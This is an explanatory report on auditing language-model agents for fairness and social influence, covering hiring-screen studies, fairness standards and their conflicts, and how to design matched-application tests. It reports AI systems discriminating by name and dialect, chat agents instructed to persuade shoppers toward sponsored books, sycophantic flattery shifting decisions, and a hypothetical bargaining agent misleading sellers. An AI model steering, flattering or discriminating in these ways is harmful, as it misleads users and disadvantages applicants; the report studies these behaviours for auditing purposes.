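# Fairness and Social Influence of Language-Model Agents in Economic and Everyday Decisions

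## Where language-model agents now judge, advise and act for people

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what text comes next. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. An LLM agent is a system that uses such a model to make or carry out decisions, rather than only to answer questions. It may turn down a job application, choose the few books a shopper sees, or agree on a price with a seller. Economists and computer scientists study the fairness of these agents, meaning whether they treat groups of people differently, and their social influence, meaning how much they change what users believe and choose. They mostly use methods that social scientists first developed to study human employers, sellers and advisers.

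### What shapes an agent's decision

An agent's behaviour has several sources, and different people control them. The developer first trains the model on text that people wrote, and the model learns regularities in that text, including associations between names, groups and occupations. Further training, called post-training, then makes the model follow instructions and norms of conduct. A company that builds a product on the model writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's input. Some products also keep a memory of notes from earlier conversations, which the software adds to the model's input.

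A short system prompt is enough to turn a language model into an agent that screens job candidates. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used the same prompt to have fourteen models act as a hiring manager, read a job posting and one candidate's profile, and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Because the prompt and the applications stayed the same, any difference between the results had to come from the models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, approved candidates with distinctively white names more often. The thirteen later models either showed no clear difference or approved candidates with distinctively Black names more often.

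Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training explain the shift. That is plausible, but they did not compare any model before and after post-training, and they tested only one model from 2023. Size may matter too. The study included two Meta models released four months apart. The smaller one leaned towards Black names more than any other model in the study, while the larger one, with almost nine times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), showed no clear racial gap.

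Experimental evidence shows that an agent's system prompt can strongly affect what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, a fifth of which the researchers had randomly marked as sponsored. When a chat agent placed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of participants chose one. When the researchers kept the same screen and the same five models but instructed the agent to persuade people to choose sponsored books, the share rose to 61.2%. A company can make such a change by editing a paragraph of text, without retraining the model, so finding no problem in a model tested on its own is weak evidence that a product built on it has none.

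Memory makes an agent's answers even less predictable. Two people can type the same question and get different answers because the agent's notes on one of them mention, for example, a disability or a low income. This is one form of personalisation, which means adapting answers to what the system knows or infers about the user. Gao and colleagues put each application to the model in a fresh conversation, so memory could not affect their results. A recruiter's assistant that keeps notes on past candidates might behave differently.

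### Four roles, and who can be harmed in each

**Judging applicants.** A shop receives 400 applications for a cashier's job, and an agent picks 30 applicants for a phone call. The applicants are the likely victims. The agent may mark someone down because of an identity cue, which is anything in a text that suggests a person's group, such as a name, pronoun, dialect or stated disability. Rejected applicants never talk to the agent and cannot see how it treated a similar person with a different name. The employer can also lose by missing a better worker or ending up in court. The same risks arise when agents rank loan applications or decide which patients should be seen first.

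**Serving users.** When an agent answers a user's question, the person at risk is the user. Someone who asks what a blood-test result means, for example, may get a vaguer or less accurate explanation because of the way they write. The problem is easy to miss because the user hasn't been refused anything. Researchers call any measured difference between groups in decisions, scores or quality of service a disparity, and a disparity in service can be seen only by comparing the answers many users receive.

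**Acting for a principal.** An agent's principal is the person it acts for. Suppose a student tells an agent to find a used bicycle for under $300, and the agent writes to sellers and agrees on a price. The student loses if the agent bargains badly. The sellers also have something at stake, and they never chose to deal with a machine. The agent might mislead a seller about a rival offer, or never contact the owner of a better bicycle just because that listing was lower on the page.

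**Influencing the person it talks to.** A user might discuss with an agent whether to move some savings into shares, then decide alone. The agent harms the user if it leads them to a belief or choice they would not have reached with fair advice. It can do this through steering, which moves the user toward an option that serves someone else, or through sycophancy, which means flattering the user or favouring their existing view. Sellers can be harmed too, since an author loses a sale each time an agent talks a reader into buying a sponsored book instead.

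Real products mix these roles. The participants in the bookshop experiment made the final choice themselves, so the agent's role was to influence them. If it had placed the order, it would have been acting for a principal. Each role has to be tested with a different comparison. An auditor compares how a screening agent treats similar applicants, what answers an assistant gives to different users, or what deals a bargaining agent negotiates. To measure influence, the auditor has to know what people would have chosen without the agent.

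### How many people use them

OpenAI reported more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The company has since reported 1.2 billion users a week. Radar Digital pointed out in *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) that this figure may count some people twice, since OpenAI acknowledges in its study that one person can have several accounts, devices or browser cookies.

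Surveys avoid that problem but disagree with one another. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), an Elon University poll, found that 65% had used a large language model in the past week alone, up from 52% in early 2025. Differences in wording and sampling probably account for much of the gap. Both polls show steep growth, but it would be unwise to rely on either for the exact level of use.

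Far more people ask chatbots about health than about politics. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, in which people described using chatbots to work out their own diagnoses and to understand laboratory results or treatments. Nearly all of those users found the information helpful, although patients often cannot easily tell whether it was correct. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that only 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, 22% of users had felt manipulated in conversations with chatbots.

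Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30 to 45% of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made a purchase with its help in December 2025. That help can range from answering one question about a product to acting as an agent that fills the shopping basket.

Figures on hiring are the weakest. Gao and colleagues note that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use screening software from one supplier, Workday. That figure does not show how many applications software rejects without human review, or how much of the software runs on language models, and no good public count of either exists. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

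### Terms from experiments

People who consult a chatbot about their savings differ from people who do not. They may be younger, richer or more worried, so simply comparing the two groups reveals little about the chatbot's effect. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by using chance to assign people to groups. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each, drawn from a set of thirty that included investing, giving to others and forecasting the stock market. Participants first stated which way they were leaning. Chance then determined whether they decided without any chat, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Those without a chat formed the control group, which shows what people decide without a chatbot. Because the groups differed only by chance at the start, any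 difference at the end that is too large to be luck must come from the chat.

A **percentage point** is the unit for the difference between two percentages. The share choosing sponsored books was 26.8% in one version of the bookshop and 61.2% in the other, a difference of 34.4 percentage points. In relative terms, the share more than doubled. Both descriptions are correct, but a reader who sees only one can easily be misled.

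The **standard deviation** is roughly the typical distance of a value from the average. Researchers use it to compare outcomes measured in different units, like those of the thirty decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's study. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between participants leaning in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. If the decision were how much of $100 to invest, and answers had a standard deviation of $20, the gap would shrink by $4.40.

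A **confidence interval** shows how precise an estimate is. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of Gao and colleagues' 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the candidate with the white name in 953 pairs, and only the one with the Black name in 443. Dividing the difference of 510 by the total number of pairs gives a gap of 2.12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43. If researchers repeated such a study many times with new samples, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true value. The interval accounts only for random variation between samples, not for the chance that a differently worded prompt would have produced a different gap.

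A difference is **statistically significant** if one that large would be surprising if there were no real effect. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect, and by convention researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Salvi and colleagues also tested an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, where 22.4% of participants chose one. With a chat agent that only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% did, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.59 after adjusting for the number of comparisons). This does not prove that the chat format had no effect, because the data are also consistent with a rise of several points. People just as often make the opposite mistake of assuming that a significant difference is important, when even a trivial difference can be significant in a very large sample.

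### Fictitious applications to human employers

Long before language models, researchers wanted to know whether employers discriminate, but they could not tell from ordinary labour statistics. Employers see things about applicants that surveys don't record, so a gap in hiring might reflect those things instead of race. Some researchers sent pairs of trained actors to interviews, but actors are expensive and no two are truly alike. Actors also know the purpose of the study and may unintentionally behave in ways that help produce the expected result.

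A matched-application test, also called a correspondence experiment, avoids these faults by using written applications that are identical except for a sign of the applicant's identity. British researchers were sending out fictitious applications by 1970, though some early studies did not fully match the applicants' qualifications. In the best-known American experiment, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 résumés, to which they assigned names at random. They chose the names by searching Massachusetts birth records for those far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records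 but which many people did not recognise as such.

Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a gap of 3.20 percentage points, or 50% in relative terms. A white name raised callbacks about as much as eight more years of experience. Better credentials raised callbacks by 2.29 points for white names and by only 0.51 for Black names, though even the larger gain narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that a callback is not a job, that a name may suggest social class as well as race, and that many people find work through acquaintances rather than advertisements.

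In 2022 Kline, Rose and Walters reported a much larger experiment in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, which also allowed comparisons between companies. They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US employers, for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each. Within thirty days employers had contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap of 2.1 percentage points is not far below the one from 2004, but employers contacted applicants with white names only 9% more often, because they contacted about three times the share of applicants overall.

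The racial gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, almost as large as the average gap itself. The worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of false accusations to 5%. The average gender gap was close to zero only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Gaps differed little between the outside firms whose software runs many companies' hiring sites, so the researchers judged screening algorithms an unlikely cause of the differences between employers. They had finished sending applications before ChatGPT was released.

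## Choosing a standard of fair treatment

In a matched-application test, the applications differ only in an identity cue, so the cue is the only plausible cause of a gap too large to be luck. Real applicants also differ in schooling, experience and other ways. When an agent selects fewer people from one group, the gap may therefore have several causes, and people disagree about which are unfair. An auditor needs to choose a standard of fairness before measuring anything, because the same decisions can meet one standard and violate another.

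### Different treatment and unequal results

US employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of their group, as when an agent accepts one of two otherwise identical applications and rejects the other because of the applicant's name. Disparate impact means that a rule applied to everyone harms one group more than others. For example, an agent that rejects every applicant with a two-year gap in employment shuts out more women than men if women more often stop work to raise children.

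The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, traces the second idea to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. The company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements held back Black workers, and neither had much to do with job performance. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Under a 1991 statute, such a case now has three steps. The worker must show that a particular practice causes a gap between groups. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap.

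Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that the law's central question, whether a hiring screen measures what the job requires, applies to software as well as it did to paper tests. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law.

Auditors need different evidence for each kind of discrimination. An auditor can detect disparate treatment by swapping the names on identical applications, but this test cannot detect the rule about employment gaps, because both versions contain the same gap. To detect that rule, the auditor has to look at decisions about a real pool of applicants.

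### Equal selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest standard compares how often the agent selects people from each group. Write D = 1 when the agent selects an applicant, and G for the applicant's group. Selection rates are equal when

P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the left side is the probability of selection for members of group a. Computer scientists call this standard statistical parity or demographic parity.

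Selection rates are rarely exactly equal across groups, and the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies adopted in 1978, give a rule of thumb for judging the difference. The auditor divides one group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get the adverse impact ratio. A ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, is a warning sign. If an agent selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio is 0.20/0.30 = 0.67, and the agent fails. If it selects 56% of one group and 54% of another, the ratio is 0.96, and it passes.

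The ratio takes no account of sample size. With 20 applicants in each group, an agent that selects six from one group (30%) and four from the other (20%) fails, though one changed decision in each group would erase the difference. With 10,000 in each group, an agent that selects 56% of one and 54% of the other passes, though chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. The gap is almost certainly real and amounts to 200 fewer selections. In the two field experiments on employers, the callback rates of 2004 give a ratio of 0.67, which fails, while the contact rates in Kline and colleagues' study give 0.92, which passes, even though the researchers identified 23 of the companies as discriminating.

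The ratio of approval rates can also hide a large gap when an agent approves nearly everyone. If it approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92, which looks close to equal, but the second group is rejected five times as often (10% versus 2%). Auditors of loan or benefit decisions should therefore report rejection rates too.

The rule's legal standing is in doubt. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines are unconstitutional. Its lawyers argue that nearly every job requirement disadvantages some group, so employers who fear being sued will start balancing their workforces by race. In their view, a requirement need only rationally serve a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests are job-related unless someone shows otherwise. Burrows would demand more, especially from software that can reject qualified people for reasons the employer cannot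 explain. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027, that would not change how other agencies use the guidelines. Some statutes require the ratio independently of the guidelines, and it remains a convenient summary whatever its legal force.

Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that equal selection rates suit hiring and admissions, where the aim may be to admit groups in equal proportion. They are also the practical choice when nobody has a reliable record of who deserved selection. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raise two objections in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. First, an employer could meet the standard by choosing the best applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other. Second, if groups differ in the outcome being predicted, the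 standard rules out even perfectly accurate decisions. For example, when two groups repay loans at different rates, a lender who approved exactly the people who would repay would violate it.

### Equal error rates and equal predictive value

Other standards bring in the truth about each applicant. Write Y = 1 for someone who is qualified, meaning that they would do the job well, and Y = 0 for someone who is not. A false positive is an unqualified person whom the agent selects, and a false negative is a qualified person whom it rejects. Error rates are equal when both of these hold:

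P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = b)

Hardt and colleagues call this pair equalized odds. They also propose a weaker version, equal opportunity, which keeps only the second line, that qualified people have the same chance of selection whatever their group. Equal opportunity fits cases where the main harm is wrongly turning someone away, such as when a triage agent sends a sick patient home. However, the data it requires may be unavailable. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot count its false negatives directly.

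Equal predictive value starts from the people the agent selected:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = b)

Predictive parity requires that the people an agent recommends turn out to be qualified at the same rate in every group. An auditor should choose this standard when someone else acts on the agent's verdict. For example, a manager who receives a shortlist wants a recommendation to be equally reliable for every group. Predictive parity is also easier to check, since it requires outcomes only for the people selected.

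All these measures depend on the recorded values of Y, including any bias in them. If "qualified" means rated well by past supervisors, and those supervisors were biased, an agent can score perfectly and still reproduce their bias.

### Why the standards conflict

Chouldechova showed that equal predictive value and equal error rates usually cannot hold together. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that is qualified. Let PPV be the predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false-positive and false-negative rates. In any group,

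FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The formula follows from counting applicants. In an example with 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, half of group A and a fifth of group B are qualified. In each group, the agent selects 80% of the qualified applicants (FNR = 0.2), and 80% of those it selects are qualified (PPV = 0.8).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 500 | 200 |
| Selected and qualified | 400 | 160 |
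| Selected but unqualified | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

Given the other numbers, the false-positive rates must be 20% for group A and 5% for the other group, so an unqualified member of group A is four times as likely to be selected. The adverse impact ratio is 0.4, a clear failure, even though the agent meets both equal opportunity and equal predictive value.

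Correcting one measure of fairness can worsen another. If the agent cut group A's false-positive rate to 5% and still found 80% of its qualified members, 94% of its selections from group A would be qualified, against 80% from group B, so a manager would have reason to trust its group A recommendations more. If it selected 350 people from each group, at least 150 of those from group B would be unqualified, because group B has only 200 qualified people.

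The argument began with COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. A false positive here harms the defendant. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as similar white defendants to be labeled high-risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides were right. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a score with equal predictive value had to have unequal error rates.

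Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores between 0 and 1. They considered three conditions. The scores should be calibrated, so that in each group 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 are qualified. Qualified people should have the same average score, s₁, in both groups, and unqualified people should have the same average score, s₀, in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, which gives p = p·s₁ + (1−p)·s₀, or p = s₀/(1 − s₁ + s₀). Groups that share s₁ and s₀ must therefore share p, unless prediction is perfect, with s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0. They also showed that meeting all three conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem covers human judges and recruiters as well as software.

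Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately recommend no single standard. Hardt and colleagues would give up equal predictive value rather than equal error rates, because equal error rates become easier to achieve as predictions improve. The burden of poor predictions then falls on the employer or lender, who can reduce it by collecting better data. This argument is good where better data exist, but weaker for a small employer with a few dozen applicants.

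These standards don't conflict in a matched-application test, because both groups submit the same applications and so have equal base rates. An agent that gives both applications in each pair the same answer satisfies all of the standards at once. The conflict returns when the agent handles real applicants.

### Similar individuals and counterfactual ones

Group averages can look fair while particular people fare badly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a standard for individuals, which they wrote as

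D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and Mx and My are their chances of each possible decision. D measures how far apart those chances are, and d measures how much the two people differ in ways that matter for the task. If two applicants differ by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, their chances of an interview may differ by at most five percentage points. Comparing chances suits language models because they can give different answers to the same application.

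The hard part of individual fairness is deciding who counts as similar. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation might set the measure publicly and leave it open to revision. An auditor should choose individual fairness when a particular person complains and there is an accepted measure of similarity, such as a published points scheme. Meeting this standard does not guarantee good decisions, since an agent that decided every case by a lottery with the same odds would also meet it.

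Counterfactual fairness compares a person with the person they would have been in another group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require that

P(D[G←a] = 1 | X = x, G = a) = P(D[G←b] = 1 | X = x, G = a)

X stands for everything the agent knows about the person apart from their group, and D[G←b] is the decision the person would have received if they had belonged to group b. To calculate D[G←b], the auditor needs a causal model, which is a set of equations describing what influences what. The auditor uses the known facts to estimate the person's hidden traits, changes the group, recalculates everything that group membership affects, and finds the new decision.

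Hiding a person's group may not be enough to ensure fair treatment, as an example from car insurance shows. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge people of that race. In Kusner and colleagues' simplest version of the example, including race in the calculation removes the overcharge. Outcome data alone may not reveal such a problem, since Hardt and colleagues proved that quite different causal processes can produce identical statistics.

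Kusner and colleagues also reply to the incompatibility results. If group membership affects who repays a loan, perhaps because prejudiced employers hire fewer people from one group, they would predict only the part of repayment that group membership did not cause. That part is unrelated to group, so the base rates no longer differ and the conflict disappears. However, this method requires a causal model that few auditors could defend in detail. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) also objects that decisions based only on traits unrelated to group will select both groups at the same rate, so the method leads back to demographic parity, the simplest standard.

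A name swap changes one line of a résumé, whereas a full counterfactual could change many. A woman who had been born a man might have attended another school, entered another trade and taken no parental leave. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) stresses that the result depends on which alternative world the researcher picks and what stays fixed in it. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, claim too much when they treat paired résumés as a direct realisation of Kusner's idea. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, more carefully describe their name swaps as a change to a surface sign of identity, and they warn that names also suggest social class and may be more or less familiar.

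Still, a name swap is a good way to test the narrow question of whether the name changes the decision, which is what an auditor looking for disparate treatment needs to know. The full counterfactual is worth attempting only when the complaint concerns the history behind an application and there is good evidence about that history.

### A tilt toward disadvantaged groups

Some recent models slightly favor women or Black applicants when everything else is equal. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) describes the underlying disagreement about fairness as one between treating individuals alike and seeking similar outcomes for groups.

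The argument for calling such a tilt a fault is that it is unfair to the person who loses. Two people submitted the same application, and one was turned down because of a name. That person may have had no part in any past injustice, and the winner may never have suffered from it. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the ban on disparate treatment protects members of majority and minority groups equally. In 2009, it had ruled against New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The city feared a disparate-impact claim, but the Court found that the city had too little evidence that it would lose one.

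Defenders of a tilt can answer that identical applications need not come from equally able people. If employers call back fewer Black applicants with the same credentials, a Black applicant with five years' experience has probably overcome more obstacles to get it. Reading that record more generously could make the judgement more accurate as well as fairer. Dwork and colleagues mention that some college admissions offices similarly add points to the test scores of students from disadvantaged groups. They also show how to equalise selection rates while treating similar people as similarly as possible. The law leaves some room for this view. The EEOC withdrew its guidance on voluntary affirmative action in June 2026, but J. J. Keller notes in *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) that the Supreme Court rulings allowing limited plans still stand.

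Much depends on whether the same record indicates more ability in one group than in another, and by how much. The answer could differ between jobs, and an applicant's name is a crude guide to what that person has been through. Even someone who accepts the case for a remedy should hesitate to rely on an untested model for it, since a correction for past discrimination should not depend on which of Gao and colleagues' two Meta models an employer installed.

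An auditor can report that a model favors one group without deciding whether that is morally justified. Yashwant and colleagues define bias as a disadvantage to any group, and auditors should use the same threshold whichever group is disadvantaged. An employer that wants a preference can then state its size and purpose and defend it openly, instead of adopting whatever preference a supplier's model has.

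## Building a test with matched applications

After choosing a standard, an auditor needs to produce decisions to measure against it. Small design choices, such as which names to use or whether to ask for a score or a salary, can reverse the result.

### Real decisions or matched versions

An auditor can compare an agent's decisions about real applicants, or create applications that differ only in an identity cue. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues did both with the same material in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). They obtained applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request, and kept the 801 that included a résumé and a recorded interview. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the job description, the résumé and a transcript of the interview, and asked for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

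On the real applications, the adverse impact ratios depended on the cut-off. When only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants. When a 4 was enough, white applicants passed more often, and at 3 the groups passed at nearly equal rates. The estimates were too imprecise to support a firm conclusion, and one group may have had better qualifications.

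To rule that out, the researchers made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing names, titles and pronouns. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three large, diverse Texas universities, since a women's college or a historically Black one would have revealed the applicant's likely gender or race. Across eight models, women scored moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally scored moderately higher than white ones. For GPT-3.5, the pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompts or changed the setting to a mostly white district in West Virginia. A later version of the study with eleven models reached the same conclusion, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*. Those models are now out of date, but the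 design is still worth copying.

Matched versions of an application cannot reveal every difference in how an agent treats groups. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from applications, but could still predict both quite accurately from the remaining text. An agent could therefore treat groups differently without reacting to names.

### Base profiles

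A base profile is the application before the auditor adds an identity cue. Real applications are the most realistic, but they contain many clues that contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband, which someone has to find and remove. Having a language model write the profiles is cheaper, but a model asked for a woman's résumé may also make it weaker. Yashwant and colleagues avoid this by writing a neutral résumé first and adding one cue in a separate step. They also advise using different families of models to write and score the résumés, in case a model gives higher scores to its own style.

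The profiles should vary in quality, because a yes-or-no test cannot show even a strong preference if the agent accepts every application. Yashwant and colleagues include candidates who don't fit the job, so they can detect when an agent promotes an unqualified person because of a cue.

The number of profiles also matters. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models but used only twelve base profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage. Sending more requests makes the estimates for those profiles more precise but provides little evidence about how the models would treat other profiles.

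### Identity cues

Names are the usual cue because almost every application has one. But *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a name rarely points to a single attribute. A model that marks down an applicant named "Tyrone" may be reacting to race, to an assumption about income, or to both, and swapping names can't show which. Some names also suggest that the applicant comes from another country.

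Using many names per group at least prevents one odd name from determining the result. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, forty for each of eight combinations of race and gender. It gives men and women of the same race the same surname, so the surname cannot cause a gender gap. Someone should also check the list for errors. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, picked names partly by how closely a language model associated them with phrases such as "Arab person". The resulting list of Arab men includes Rajesh, a common Indian name.

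Pronouns and titles indicate gender but not race, and "Mrs." also indicates that a woman is married. A direct statement, such as "I am 58" or "I use a wheelchair", is the clearest cue, and for disability there may be no natural alternative. Stating one's race is less realistic because few applicants do so. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of indicating a user's identity to seven models and found that highly explicit cues produced larger differences between groups. A test that relies on such cues may therefore overstate the differences that occur in ordinary use.

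Affiliations are a more natural way to suggest identity. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) adds an award or a role in an organisation to the end of a résumé. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, made 4,000 nameless variants of 100 résumés for Singapore. Models could infer ethnicity from the listed languages alone, and hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. They favoured the versions that suggested Chinese or white men. But an affiliation can also be an achievement, such as leading a society of Black engineers, so the comparison résumé needs an equally impressive entry.

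### Dialect as a cue

Dialect differs from the other cues because it changes the wording of the whole text. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known test. It pairs 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, with translations into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The test was also run on unpaired tweets. The models judged the writer from the text alone, and the prompt never mentioned race.

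The models matched dialect speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of dialect speakers and 62.1% of standard speakers. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they sentenced 27.7% of dialect speakers and 22.8% of standard speakers to death rather than life in prison. Yet when the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the newest models in the study, gave only positive descriptions. Some of the other models dated from 2019.

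Later tests show that the dialect penalty persists in newer models. Törnberg wrote fifteen short self-introductions in both dialects and gave them to nineteen models, including GPT-5. All nineteen called the writer hireable less often when the text was in dialect, by 30.5 percentage points on average. In a separate test, the same models called people with Black names hireable 3.1 percentage points more often than people with white names, so an audit that used only names would have missed the dialect penalty. Still, the introductions contained statements like "I enjoy quiet moments at home" and almost nothing about skills, so the gap on a full résumé could be much smaller. The result matters most for agents that read chats or interview transcripts, because few people write a résumé in dialect.

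*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) reports a result in the same direction, though from a tiny sample. When asked to choose between janitor and software engineer, Anthropic's Claude Haiku assigned 14 of 15 dialect speakers the janitor job but split standard speakers almost evenly between the two.

Hofmann and colleagues found that openly mentioning race hid the prejudice, but this part of their finding is less secure. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) found in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* that labelling the tweets by dialect made the bias worse, as did showing both versions together. The two results may be compatible, since Hofmann's team named a group of people and Kondapally's team named a way of writing. Post-training may teach models to speak well of the group without teaching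 them to respect its dialect.

### Checking and comparing cues

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of cue matters. They sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice on health, pay and law, and signalled race through first names, dialect, earlier conversations or a direct statement. The right answer never depended on race. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, the model favoured Black users under at least one cue and white users under another, both by more than chance would explain. In 32.4% of cases, an audit with a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about which group the model favoured. The researchers recommend using several cues and reporting each result separately. This is better than averaging the results, which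 could hide gaps in opposite directions.

An auditor should also check whether the model detects the cue, by asking it in a separate conversation who the applicant seems to be. In Gaebler and colleagues' study, the models' answers usually matched the intended race and gender more than 90% of the time. GPT-5.2, one of the models Tonneau and colleagues tested, identified a user as Black in 99.3% of cases when told the user was Black, but in only 9% to 36% when given a first name instead. Gaebler's team used full names chosen to be distinctive, while Tonneau's team let the model answer "unknown". If a model doesn't infer race from the name, finding no gap is weak evidence of how it would treat someone whose race it recognised.

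This check also has limits. OLMo 2, another of the models, never identified a dialect speaker as Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of any other model. The grammar or the simpler sentences probably caused the change. Worse advice harms the user whatever the cause, but the developer would need a different fix.

### Prompt, output format and repetition

The auditor should fix the prompt and output format before collecting any data, using the product's own where they exist. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) compared scores from 0 to 100 with shortlisting decisions and concluded that an employer must validate the model and the decision rule together for each job.

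A useful ranking test has to mix applications of different quality. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one application under different names, the models declared a tie every time. The models also declared ties when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so we can't infer anything about racial bias from these results. The test also has to rotate the names until each group has appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position on the list.

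For scores and yes-or-no decisions, the simplest safeguard is to cross cues with profiles by putting every name on every profile. Twelve profiles and forty names make 480 applications. A human employer would notice the same résumé arriving forty times, but a model that starts each conversation afresh has no record of the earlier applications.

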